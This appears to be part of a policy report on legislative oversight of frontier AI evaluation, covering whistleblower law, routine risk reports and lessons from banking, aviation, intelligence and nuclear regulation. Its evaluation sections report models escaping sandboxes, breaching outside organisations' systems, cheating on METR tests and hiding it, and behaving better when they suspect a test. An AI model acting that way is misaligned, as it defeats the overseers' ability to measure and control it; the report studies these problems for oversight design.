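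The list also omits outside evaluators. This matters for the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in the autumn, whom the company had accused of sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*. Even if all three were safety employees warning of a grave danger, SB 53 would not clearly have protected that disclosure. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) argued that the dismissals exposed the risks of self-policing. Koch helps AI whistleblowers speak out, so he is not neutral, but the gap in the law exists whatever the three researchers did.

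The disclosure that moved Congress most in 2026 was the letter Jacob Coxon wrote when he resigned from Anthropic in September. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, cared more about beating competitors than about safety. The letter drew more than 100 million views within days and brought three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate together behind one bill, according to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026). His account of the companies' priorities may be right, but the letter contained little that a committee could verify as it could a test result or an incident log. The year's most detailed evidence about escaped agents came from the companies' own reviews and from outside investigators.

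Going directly to Congress can also be risky. Six whistleblowers gave a Senate subcommittee information about child safety at Meta for a hearing in September 2025, and four of them stayed anonymous. In July 2026 Senator Chuck Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had since dismissed two anonymous whistleblowers for cooperating. Grassley set out the allegation in *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026). It remains unproven and does not concern frontier AI safety, but an AI researcher deciding whether to contact a senator would probably take it into account.

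Grassley's own bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would fill several of these gaps. It would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies, whatever their job. It would cover breaches of federal law and also a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. He introduced it in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the House bill on the testing centre, it will lapse in January unless both chambers pass it.

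## Whether routine makes risk assessments informative or a formality

Companies now assess frontier AI regularly. Californian developers summarise the risks of their internal models every three months, Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028, and Anthropic published at least nine system cards between February and November 2026. People who do this work so often may get better at it, but they may also start writing these documents mainly because a release date is approaching.

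### What repetition adds

Repeating a test makes it more useful. Anthropic puts its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything outside, and gives them more than 1,800 tasks, most of which they can solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39% of the tasks, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The 39% would mean little on its own, because Anthropic designed the test to provoke escapes. The fall to 3.1% suggests that Anthropic is fixing the problem, although the newer models may also be better at recognising a test.

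Reviewers learn from repetition too. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) described *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for reports the company might later have to write. METR reviewed that pilot, and in 2026 it reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 and part of Anthropic's February risk report. In reviewing the February report, METR (2026) could draw on confidential information from an earlier review, and it read the evidence closely enough to notice that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no".

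A regular series also makes omissions visible. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, has two sections on tests by Britain's AISI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, lists none in its contents. A reader who didn't know that AISI had lost access could still have seen that its results were missing. AISI tested the next version, Mythos 5.2, before its release in November.

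### How checking becomes a ritual

In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power tried to explain why Britain had begun to audit much more of its public life with little evidence that the audits worked. Auditors cannot watch everything an organisation does, so they examine its controls and records, which gives the organisation a reason to produce records they can examine. In some organisations, staff keep this paperwork separate from the real work, which carries on as before, while in others the work itself shifts towards whatever is easy to check. Either kind of organisation can get a clean report that reassures readers without informing them much. When such an organisation fails, people usually demand more auditing, because nobody had established what the earlier audits could detect.

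The sociologist Diane Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) describes how experts examined a danger and still accepted it. On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, which the design was not supposed to allow. Each time, engineers at NASA and its contractor Morton Thiokol analysed the damage, found reasons to consider it tolerable and took their conclusion through a formal review. The shuttles kept returning safely, so each decision supported the next. In January 1986 a seal failed after a very cold night and seven astronauts died. Vaughan called the gradual acceptance of damage the "normalization of deviance", and found that the people involved had largely followed the rules.

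The closest precedent for the documents AI companies now write is the safety case for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft, which the Nimrod Review examined in 2009. Fourteen British servicemen died in 2006 when a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the review, concluded that a competent safety case would have exposed the danger. The people who prepared the case assumed the aircraft was safe because the fleet had flown for more than 30 years, and they treated the work as paperwork. BAE Systems, which drew up the case, left about 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", and the Ministry of Defence's project team signed it off anyway. Haddon-Cave wanted future cases to be short, easy to understand and renamed "risk cases", so that their writers would not start from the belief that the equipment was safe.

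### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's record is a good test of these ideas because the company publishes so much. It releases a risk report every three to six months, and each system card updates the assessment in the latest one, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Both the reports and the cards rate the danger that a model acts against its makers' intentions with catastrophic results, known as misalignment, on a scale where "low" is worse than "very low".

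The risk rating barely changed over nine months. Bowman and colleagues called the risk very low but not fully negligible in October 2025, and Anthropic used almost the same words about Opus 4.6 in February. In April, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview rated the risk very low but higher than for previous models. The company kept that rating for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8*. On 24 July, it rated the risk from Opus 5 as very low.

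By then Anthropic was basing new risk ratings on old ones. It had rated Fable 5's risk very low, and it gave Opus 5 the same rating because the newer model was no more capable overall and showed no new worrying traits. This saves effort, and Anthropic says it may skip expensive trials for models that do not advance the frontier, because the results would probably not change the assessment. But an error in the first rating would carry over to every rating that depends on it.

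The rating changed because of incidents. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July, announced that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during evaluations. Anthropic's risk report of 14 August raised the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low", Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The Mythos 5.1 card attributes the change to "increased uncertainty" after the disclosures, so the new rating reflects Anthropic's reduced confidence more than any sudden change in its models. Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, was the first Opus model to launch with the worse rating.

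| Document | Risk of misalignment | Weapons thresholds | Outside testers or reviewers | Related decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 card, 24 July, 193 pages | Very low | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no | AISI | Kept the same biological safeguards as Opus 4.8; allowed searches for flaws in source code |
| Risk report, 14 August, 186 pages | Low | Covers all models; CB-2 definition changed since February | METR and SecureBio, each for part of the report | No plan to release Model 2, an internal model |
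| Mythos 5.1 card, 1 September, 210 pages | Low | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no | METR | Wider safety margin on cyber requests |
| Opus 5.5 card, 22 September | Low | CB-1 yes, CB-2 no | Outside testers, unnamed in the summary | Stronger biological safeguards than Opus 5; temporarily wider cyber margin |
| Mythos 5.2 card, 9 November | Low | CB-2 no | AISI, METR and Frontier Design | About 55% fewer blocked requests than Fable 5.1 |

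CB-1 means a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known chemical or biological weapon. CB-2 means a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. The row for Opus 5.5 comes from its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

The documents from the first half of the year followed a similar pattern:

- **February:** the Opus 4.6 card ran to 212 pages, by the count of ypyl (2026), in *Anthropic Releases Claude Opus 4.6 System Card*. METR reviewed the sabotage report that went with it. Anthropic also published its first full risk report, of about 100 pages, and METR reviewed the section on automated research.
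- **April:** Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public because of its hacking abilities. The Opus 4.7 card followed on 16 April, with 232 pages according to longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*.
- **May:** Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the frontier.
- **June:** Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the second finding "a much less clear judgment" than before. METR and AISI both tested the model, and only selected partners received it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 rated the alignment risk very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models.

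### Which warnings fit

Vaughan's account fits the period before August fairly well. In July Anthropic reported that Opus 5 had tried to get round safety filters or network restrictions during internal use in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions (single outputs from the model), a rate it described as comparable to Mythos 5's. The September card gives the same upper limit for similar conduct by Mythos 5.1, and also reports very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with permission checks switched off. Matching the previous model's rate does not show that the rate was ever acceptable. A percentage also doesn't show how many cases there were; 0.01% of 100 million completions would be 10,000.

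However, Anthropic raised its rating after breaches that are not reported to have hurt anyone, whereas NASA kept flying until people died. Anthropic also changed its routine tests. The September card has a section that the July card lacks, on whether the model attempts hacking outside its assigned task. The November card added a test of whether the model publishes harmful content to public package registries, from which programmers download shared code.

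The Nimrod Review is most relevant to the section on automated research in February's report. METR agreed with Anthropic that there was very little risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence outside the report, including METR's own tests. METR would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. Anthropic's conclusion was probably right, but its argument was inadequate. Relying on such an argument does no harm while the conclusion is true, but Anthropic would have little warning if a later model made it false.

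Power's worry about paperwork is harder to assess. The five documents listed above at 186 pages or more total over 1,000 pages, and few legislators will read them. But the blogger thezvi, who had doubted the value of periodic reports, changed his mind in his post *Anthropic Risk Report* because almost everything in the August report was new and some of it was alarming. Published corrections also suggest that somebody checks the text. Three days after publishing the Mythos Preview update, Anthropic corrected it to make clear that attackers had tested only one key component of its monitoring system.

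Anthropic's assessments appear to have affected safeguards more than release dates. The summaries of the Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 cards mention no delay. In the last two, Anthropic attributed wider margins to the models' greater abilities. According to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*, the company's chief executive said the decision to postpone training its next model was a precaution, not a response to any incident or well-founded concern. That delay is evidence of caution, but we can learn little from it about whether the published assessments influence decisions.

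### What the measurements can bear

Evaluators can assess risk sincerely and still rely on a number that means very little. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR defines a task's length as the time a skilled person needs to complete it. To estimate the horizon, METR gives the model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to the model's success rate and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

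In June 2026 METR tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way, and the model cheated. It exploited bugs in the test environment, extracted hidden solutions and tried to cover its tracks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* describes. It had the highest rate of cheating recorded for any publicly tested model. METR (2026) published three estimates:

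| How METR scored the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The estimates differ so much because the longest tasks largely determine where the curve crosses 50%, and excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of those tasks. The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Each way of scoring has some merit. A user who wants honest work would count cheating as failure, but someone worried about what a model could achieve by any means might count it as success.

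Suppose a company had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's standard method put Sol at 11.3 hours, level with Opus 4.6, a model from February. Sol would fall well below the company's threshold by that method, but above it if METR left out the cheating. A company that only needed to complete a form could report 11.3 hours. METR considered none of its three figures robust and also relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, so the routine test remained informative even though its main number had failed.

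Tests can also become too easy. In Anthropic's test of how well a model can run a covert influence campaign, a version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored within the range that the company associates with one of its danger thresholds. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated (models now score too close to the maximum for it to measure further progress) and used simulated people as targets. Both are fair scientific reasons, but if Anthropic treats low scores as reassuring and blames high scores on the test, the threshold can never change a decision. Anthropic needs a harder test before its next model is ready.

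The company has the same difficulty with automated research. In August it kept its risk rating at low but had less confidence in it, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to a report carried by Webull. Anthropic looks for, among other things, a sustained doubling in the pace of its research because of AI. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi disputes Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold, citing a METR estimate from November that AI was speeding up research inside the company by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as three. The estimate does not settle the matter, because it concerned a different internal model and is too uncertain to show whether the pace had doubled.

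Biological tests have become more detailed but not much more decisive. In one exercise, graders estimated that experts would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their plans without Mythos 5.2, up from 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. No plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. thezvi agreed that the model fell short of CB-2 but wanted to know what number would have crossed it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company also changed its definitions of the thresholds for novel weapons and automated research between its February and August risk reports. The new definitions may well be better, but "not crossed" does not mean quite the same thing in the August report as it did in February.

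### Models that recognise a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in ordinary use. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed this suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledged that this makes their behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict.

Changes in how often a model suspects it is being tested can distort the trend in recorded misconduct. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of tasks when it suspects a test and in 10% when it does not. If it suspects a test 80% of the time, evaluators will record misconduct in 2.8% of tasks. If the next version misbehaves at the same two rates but suspects a test 95% of the time, they will record about 1.5%. The company could report that misconduct had almost halved, although the model would behave no better with anyone it believed to be a real user.

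Nobody has shown that this explains the fall in Anthropic's sandbox figures from 39% to 3.1%. Better training is at least as plausible. But the most recent model both escaped least and voiced the most suspicion that it was being tested, so the score alone is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Anthropic also monitors models during training and examines transcripts of internal use and the model's internal activity. This evidence helps because a model may not treat these situations as tests. In its August report, Anthropic lists as a limit of its argument the possibility that test awareness is more common than it believes.

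Dan Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote in an open statement that "we are losing the ability to evaluate" models when they believe nobody is watching. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research was more optimistic in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. He said there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of a long-term goal, though he thought it very difficult to apply test results outside the test setting.

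Outside testers have little time to design better tests. SecureBio agreed to five business days with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reduced the scope of its work, but received only four days. The voluntary standard it follows, AEF-1, suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. The Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 summaries name outside testers but do not say how many days they had. SecureBio's shortfall became public because AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under, which is an argument for routine requirements of this kind.

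### When the test causes the harm

Evaluators have to give a model realistic opportunities to misbehave, and in 2026 some of these tests harmed outsiders. In Anthropic's misconfigured tests, models reached the internet from a third party's evaluation environment, or while interacting with one, and then entered three organisations' systems. Irregular also ran evaluations that caused harm. At AISI, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs. The attack on Hugging Face began in an evaluation.

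Experienced testers ran these evaluations, so better-trained staff will not be enough to prevent such accidents. Routine may have made the accidents more likely, if testers stopped checking whether a familiar test environment was still sealed. Anthropic's own transcripts contained the evidence of its breaches, but the company did not find it until another developer's disclosure prompted a special search.

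The evaluators mostly held themselves to account. Anthropic chose to search its records, publish what it found and encourage other companies to do the same. It deserves credit for that, but there was no forum, in Bovens's terms, that could question its account or impose consequences. Irregular presumably answers to its clients, who may have their own reasons to keep an accident quiet. No statute requires AISI to tell Parliament when a test goes wrong. California's reporting law did not cover the attack on Hugging Face, so it probably would not have covered these cases either, though that attack did at least lead to a lawsuit.

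Anthropic's trustees could provide some oversight from inside the company. Anthropic says that since April they have been able to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the company's choice of reviewers. But those powers concern the reports, and even a thorough review of a report would not have sealed the test environments. Anyone who runs dangerous evaluations, including a government institute, should have to report accidents to someone who did not commission the test.

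### Signs that an assessment matters

After Anthropic's chief executive promised a more careful pace, Exame's *Do fim do mundo ao próximo Claude* (2026) asked how the promise would change the company's products. It suggested that longer evaluations, restricted abilities or delayed releases would be evidence of a change. Similar signs can help distinguish a useful risk assessment from a formality, though outsiders can measure only some of them.

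| Sign | Can outsiders calculate it? | Anthropic's record |
|---|---|---|
| Share of assessments that delay or change a release | Partly; planned release dates are usually private | No delay in three summaries; wider safety margins in two |
| Developer states beforehand what result would change its decision | Yes, from its published policy | CB-2 has a definition in words, but thezvi could not tell what score would meet it |
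| Days that outside testers had with the model | Only if the tester or developer discloses them | Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 summaries name testers without giving days |
| Share of a reviewer's criticisms that the developer accepts | Yes, if both versions of the text and the reviews are public | METR reviewed February's section on automated research before and after revision |
| New tests after an incident | Yes, by comparing successive cards | Out-of-task hacking added in September |
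| Share of serious problems that routine checks find first | No, without internal records | A special search found the three breaches |

The share of assessments that change a release is the most direct sign of whether they are informative, but it can mislead. A company that fixes faults during training may rarely need to stop a launch, and a company could cite safety as the reason for a delay when the product was late anyway. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is strong evidence that its tests could block a model, but one case can't show how often that happens. It would be suspicious if no assessment changed a release over many years while outsiders kept finding serious faults after launch.

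An auditor could calculate this share if, before final testing began, the developer shared its planned release date, its planned safeguards and the results that would make it reconsider. After the launch, the auditor would publish how many of those plans had changed and which test results had led to the changes. The developer could keep the dates confidential.

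## What the oversight of banking, aviation, intelligence and nuclear power shows

Legislators often oversee work they cannot publish and may not be able to read in full. AI developers withhold their training methods, AISI withholds the details of its jailbreaks, and American officials may keep test scores secret. Banks, aircraft makers, intelligence agencies and nuclear power stations also have good reasons for secrecy, and legislatures have overseen them for decades with mixed results.

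### Banking

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with bank examiners on the premise that a large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, Clubic reported. In the United States, the Federal Reserve, the central bank, supervises many banks through its regional Reserve Banks. A dedicated team reads a large bank's internal risk reports and meets its managers regularly. The team assigned to Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology companies, had 15 members by December 2022, according to the Federal Reserve.

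In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that the banking comparison works against Anthropic, because METR's team of six would spend most of its time keeping up with the company's internal documents. Bank examiners can also start enforcement action, but METR can't.

Most of what examiners write is confidential, mainly because news of a bad rating could frighten depositors into withdrawing their money. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) protects examination reports, letters between examiners and the bank, and anything derived from them, whoever holds them. Examiners can see almost everything. Since July 2026 they have been able to read the most sensitive files, such as diagrams of a bank's computer network, on the bank's own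 systems without taking copies. Mondaq's *Banking Agencies Coordinate Handling Of Highly Sensitive Examination Information* (2026) links this change to a 2025 break-in at one regulator's email system, and notes that a bank still may not simply withhold a file. Anthropic could let METR read its models' architecture in the same way.

Congress learns little about individual banks while they are open. The Fed's vice chair for supervision must testify twice a year, and regulators publish some totals, such as the number of problem banks. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures and Congressional Oversight* (2023), Congress has considered requiring regulators to tell its committees in confidence which banks are badly rated. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, has used confidential files in its reviews. When a failure costs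 the deposit insurance fund a material sum, an inspector general must investigate and publish a version of the findings.

Silicon Valley Bank's collapse in March 2023 tested this kind of oversight. According to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the bank's assets roughly tripled in two years, from $71 billion to $211 billion. In May 2021 examiners still rated its liquidity, meaning its ability to pay depositors who wanted their money back, as strong. A new team found weaknesses that November and considered downgrading the bank's governance rating, but officials decided they lacked the evidence to overturn a recent satisfactory rating. They downgraded governance in August 2022. The agreement that would have required the bank to fix its weaknesses was still a draft on 9 March 2023, when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. California's regulator closed the bank the next day.

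Secrecy made the supervisors' position more awkward. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, sat on the board of the Reserve Bank that supervised his company. Officials considered removing him after discussing the downgrade, but kept him to avoid revealing confidential information, according to ABA Banking Journal (2023). Secrecy also made it hard for Congress to ask why a bank with 31 unresolved findings faced no enforcement action. Fed headquarters, which did know about the findings, had rated the San Francisco Reserve Bank's supervision "Strong" or "Effective" every year since 2019.

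The examiners had access and legal powers that AI evaluators lack, and they still acted too late. GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024) found that the Fed's procedures often gave no measurable criteria for moving from a warning to enforcement, which could have contributed to the delay. In August 2026 the Fed told GAO that it was still evaluating those procedures.

Congress received much more information after SVB failed. Within seven weeks the Federal Reserve had published its own review, by staff who had not supervised the bank. It also released 25 documents, including examination reports that it would normally keep confidential. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2023) came out on the same day.

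These documents still matter because officials disagree about what went wrong. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and less assertive supervision after 2018. In September 2026 Michelle Bowman, now the vice chair for supervision, presented preliminary findings from the consultancy Starling, which instead blamed a culture of risk aversion and confusion over who could make decisions. NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026) reported that the Fed had not released Starling's full report. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused the Fed of trying to "rewrite history", and later asked who had let some outside experts see the report early (Hill, 2026, *Warren Presses Fed For Details Of Early SVB Report Access*).

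Bowman also said in October that none of the 54 findings examiners had issued since 2019 addressed SVB's core interest-rate and liquidity risks, according to The Ritz Herald's *Fed’s Bowman Calls for Clearer Accountability in Bank Supervision After SVB Lessons*. The Fed's 2023 list of findings includes six on liquidity and one on how the bank modelled interest rates. She may have meant that these seven concerned the bank's planning rather than its risky positions. Outsiders can examine her claim only because the Fed published the list.

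### Aviation

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has to approve an aircraft's design before American airlines can fly it, but it leaves much of the checking to manufacturers' employees. At the time of the 737 MAX crashes, about 1,500 people at Boeing did this work, and an FAA office of about 45 supervised them. Like an AI developer's safety team, these employees are paid by the company whose product they check, but they formally represent the government.

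Boeing's design data remain confidential as trade secrets. Flyers Rights, a passengers' group, sued for documents about the changes that allowed the MAX to fly again, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2023 that the FAA could withhold them.

Congress did not routinely receive certification files either. It heard from the head of the FAA and read reports by GAO and the transport department's inspector general. In 2015 the inspector general warned that the FAA had no effective way to decide how many staff it needed to supervise delegated work, or to focus that supervision on the greatest risks. Legislators had therefore been warned about weaknesses in the FAA's supervision, but not about problems with the aircraft itself.

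Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The House Transportation Committee investigated for 18 months and obtained about 600,000 pages of documents. Its September 2020 report describes a 2012 simulator session in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly, a delay that could have been catastrophic in flight. Four Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about the result, but the committee found no evidence that any of them told the agency.

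The committee also published an FAA analysis, made after the first crash, which estimated that the MAX might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair, and the second crash came about three months later. Congress obtained the estimate only through its investigation, although neither trade secrets nor national security seems a good reason to withhold such a figure from a committee.

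The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report, and leading Republicans argued that other expert reviews did not support dismantling the delegation system. Congress kept delegation but reformed it in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, and managers may not interfere with their work. A similar law could protect selected members of an AI developer's safety team and require them to report serious dangers to a regulator. Such a law would work only if the regulator had enough engineers to understand the reports.

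The MAX had also passed certification under the FAA's rules, so a compliance audit like Illinois's could miss a comparable danger.

### Intelligence

Specialists do most of the routine inspection of intelligence agencies. In Britain, inspectors working for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge, check how the agencies use surveillance powers. In the United States, the agencies have inspectors general. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC) and the two intelligence committees in Congress question the agencies' leaders and carry out longer inquiries.

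The Prime Minister nominates the nine members of the UK's Intelligence and Security Committee (ISC), and Parliament appoints them. Ministers cannot serve. In the US, the House and Senate each choose the members of their own intelligence committee, so the President cannot keep a critic off either one. Members of Congress do not need a security clearance to hold office, but committee staff need one for their jobs.

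Almost everything these committees hear is secret. The Prime Minister can require the ISC to remove passages that would harm the agencies' work, and the published text marks the gaps with asterisks. The Prime Minister can also delay a report. The ISC sent its report on Russia to Boris Johnson in October 2019, but Parliament and the public did not see it until July 2020, after a general election.

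American law gives the committees a stronger right to information than the ISC has. The President must keep them "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant failures. The committees also write the annual bill that authorises the agencies' budgets. The ISC can require information from the agencies, but ministers can veto the disclosure of sensitive material, and the committee normally examines operations only after they have ended. Parliament as a whole receives the ISC's published reports.

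After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the CIA mistreated detainees in a secret interrogation programme that it initially disclosed to only a few congressional leaders. The full Senate Intelligence Committee learned of the programme in September 2006, on the day President Bush announced it publicly. Committee staff later reviewed more than six million pages of CIA records. In 2014 the committee published a summary of about 500 pages, while the full report of more than 6,000 pages stayed classified. The committee concluded that the CIA had repeatedly given Congress inaccurate information, which the CIA and most Republicans on the committee disputed. CIA employees had also improperly searched computer files used by the committee's staff, and the agency's director apologised.

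In 2007 the ISC reported that it had found no evidence of British complicity in "extraordinary rendition", the secret transfer of suspects. It gained stronger powers in 2013 and began a new inquiry with access to original records. In 2018 it reported that British personnel had witnessed the mistreatment of detainees on at least 13 occasions. It ended the inquiry early because the government would not let it question some of the officers involved.

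Both committees learned far more from original records than from briefings by the agencies' leaders. A confidential committee on AI would therefore need the right to see AISI's test results and its correspondence with developers, not just to hear from its director. It would also need staff who worked for Parliament. In 2025 the ISC complained that its dependence on the Cabinet Office, parts of which it oversees, threatened its independence. AISI is now part of the Cabinet Office, so an AI committee that depended on that department could face the same problem.

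### Nuclear power

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. They normally stay for no more than seven years, so that they do not become too close to the plant's staff. Plant owners fund most of the commission's work through compulsory fees, but they cannot choose their inspectors. A similar arrangement would remove much of the conflict of interest in AI auditing without leaving taxpayers to pay the whole bill.

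The commission withholds trade secrets and information that would help someone attack a plant, but it publishes most of its safety inspection reports and colour-codes each significant problem by seriousness. Owners must report a declared emergency to the commission within an hour, and the public can usually read a notice soon afterwards.

Congress receives a yearly report on "abnormal occurrences", which the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 defines as unscheduled events that the commission considers significant for public health or safety. The report must give:

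- the date and place;
- the nature and probable consequences of the event;
- its cause or causes;
- the action taken to prevent it from happening again.

The commission must also try to tell the public the basic facts within 15 days of learning of the event. Legislators could ask much better questions if California adopted this list for its anonymised summaries of AI incidents.

A yearly report also has limits, as the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio showed. In March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a steel lining about a centimetre thick to contain the pressure. The previous autumn, the commission's staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of the year, but they let it run until mid-February after the owner objected. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's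 costs had strongly influenced the decision, a finding the commission's chairman disputed. Resident inspectors had worked at the plant throughout. An annual report could not have warned Congress about a hole that nobody had recognised, but members might have learned something from a notice that officials had postponed the inspection.

The commission sets its own criteria for an abnormal occurrence, so it could exclude an important event, as California did with the Hugging Face attack. It partly solves this with an appendix for events that did not meet the criteria but attracted attention. An AI law could require a similar appendix.

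### Experts who work for the legislature

A committee with access to secret test results still needs someone to explain them. Congress created its own Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) through a 1972 act. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw it. The OTA produced about 750 reports before a new Republican majority stopped its funding in 1995, saving roughly $20 million a year. Critics thought its reports took too long and that other bodies could do the work. Congress never repealed the act, so it could reopen the office by funding it again.

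OTA's study of President Reagan's missile defence programme shows why legislators might want their own experts. The office gave Congress a classified report in 1987 and published a version in 1988 without several chapters that the Pentagon had not cleared. In the published version, the office still warned of a significant chance that the system's software would fail catastrophically the first time it was used in a real war. The Pentagon, which was promoting the programme, had little reason to emphasise that possibility.

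GAO has taken over some of this work. In 2019 it created a Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics team, which has since grown to more than 100 people. GAO has a legal right to federal agencies' records, so a committee could ask it to examine how CAISI chooses its tests and whether developers act on the results. GAO has no general right to inspect AI companies, and its reports often take many months.

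Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST), which dates from 1989, is much smaller. Its advisers and visiting doctoral students write short, impartial briefings that outside experts review. MPs could learn from a POST briefing what a time horizon measures, but the office has no right to inspect AISI's unpublished work. Parliament could instead appoint a few specialists with security clearance to work for the committee that oversees AISI. AISI would have to treat them as Parliament's staff, even if some had worked for AISI or a developer.

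### What would carry over to AI

Keeping ratings secret, as bank supervisors do, is the least suitable model for AI. A bad rating can start a run that destroys a bank, but an AI company's models do not become more dangerous when customers leave. An AI regulator could therefore publish an overall judgement of each developer, as the nuclear commission does for each plant, while keeping jailbreak methods and model designs confidential.

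The small number of developers also makes anonymous reporting less useful. A regulator can publish a total for thousands of banks without revealing which one is in trouble. If it announced that one of six AI developers had failed to fix a serious fault, journalists would try to guess which one, and the other five would want to clear their names. Officials could give the name to a confidential committee, or publish it if that would not help an attacker. But inspecting so few developers would take fewer people. Assigning a team as large as the one that supervised SVB to each of the six would take 90 people, fewer than AISI's technical staff, although they would be hard to recruit.

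AI's pace is a bigger obstacle. Examiners took 15 months to replace SVB's May 2021 rating. At the rate AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double about three times in that period. An annual hearing would leave legislators with old information. The American duty to keep committees currently informed would suit AI better, with prompt notice when a developer withdraws access, a model crosses a danger threshold or an agent escapes from a test.

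Without settled standards, it is premature to delegate oversight to AI developers' staff, as aviation regulators did to Boeing's engineers. Those engineers had detailed federal rules to apply, whereas AI developers' staff would mostly be applying rules their own company had written. The lack of standards also makes automatic enforcement harder. Banking law requires regulators to act when a bank's capital falls, but GAO points out that capital often falls only after other signs of trouble. A law that required action at a particular AI test score could also trigger too late, especially if models had learned to recognise the test.

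Members of a confidential committee would also need a way to act on a warning they could not repeat. Congress's intelligence committees can put conditions on an agency's budget. Parliament could let an AI committee require a minister to state publicly, by a set deadline, whether the government had accepted the committee's advice, without revealing the advice.
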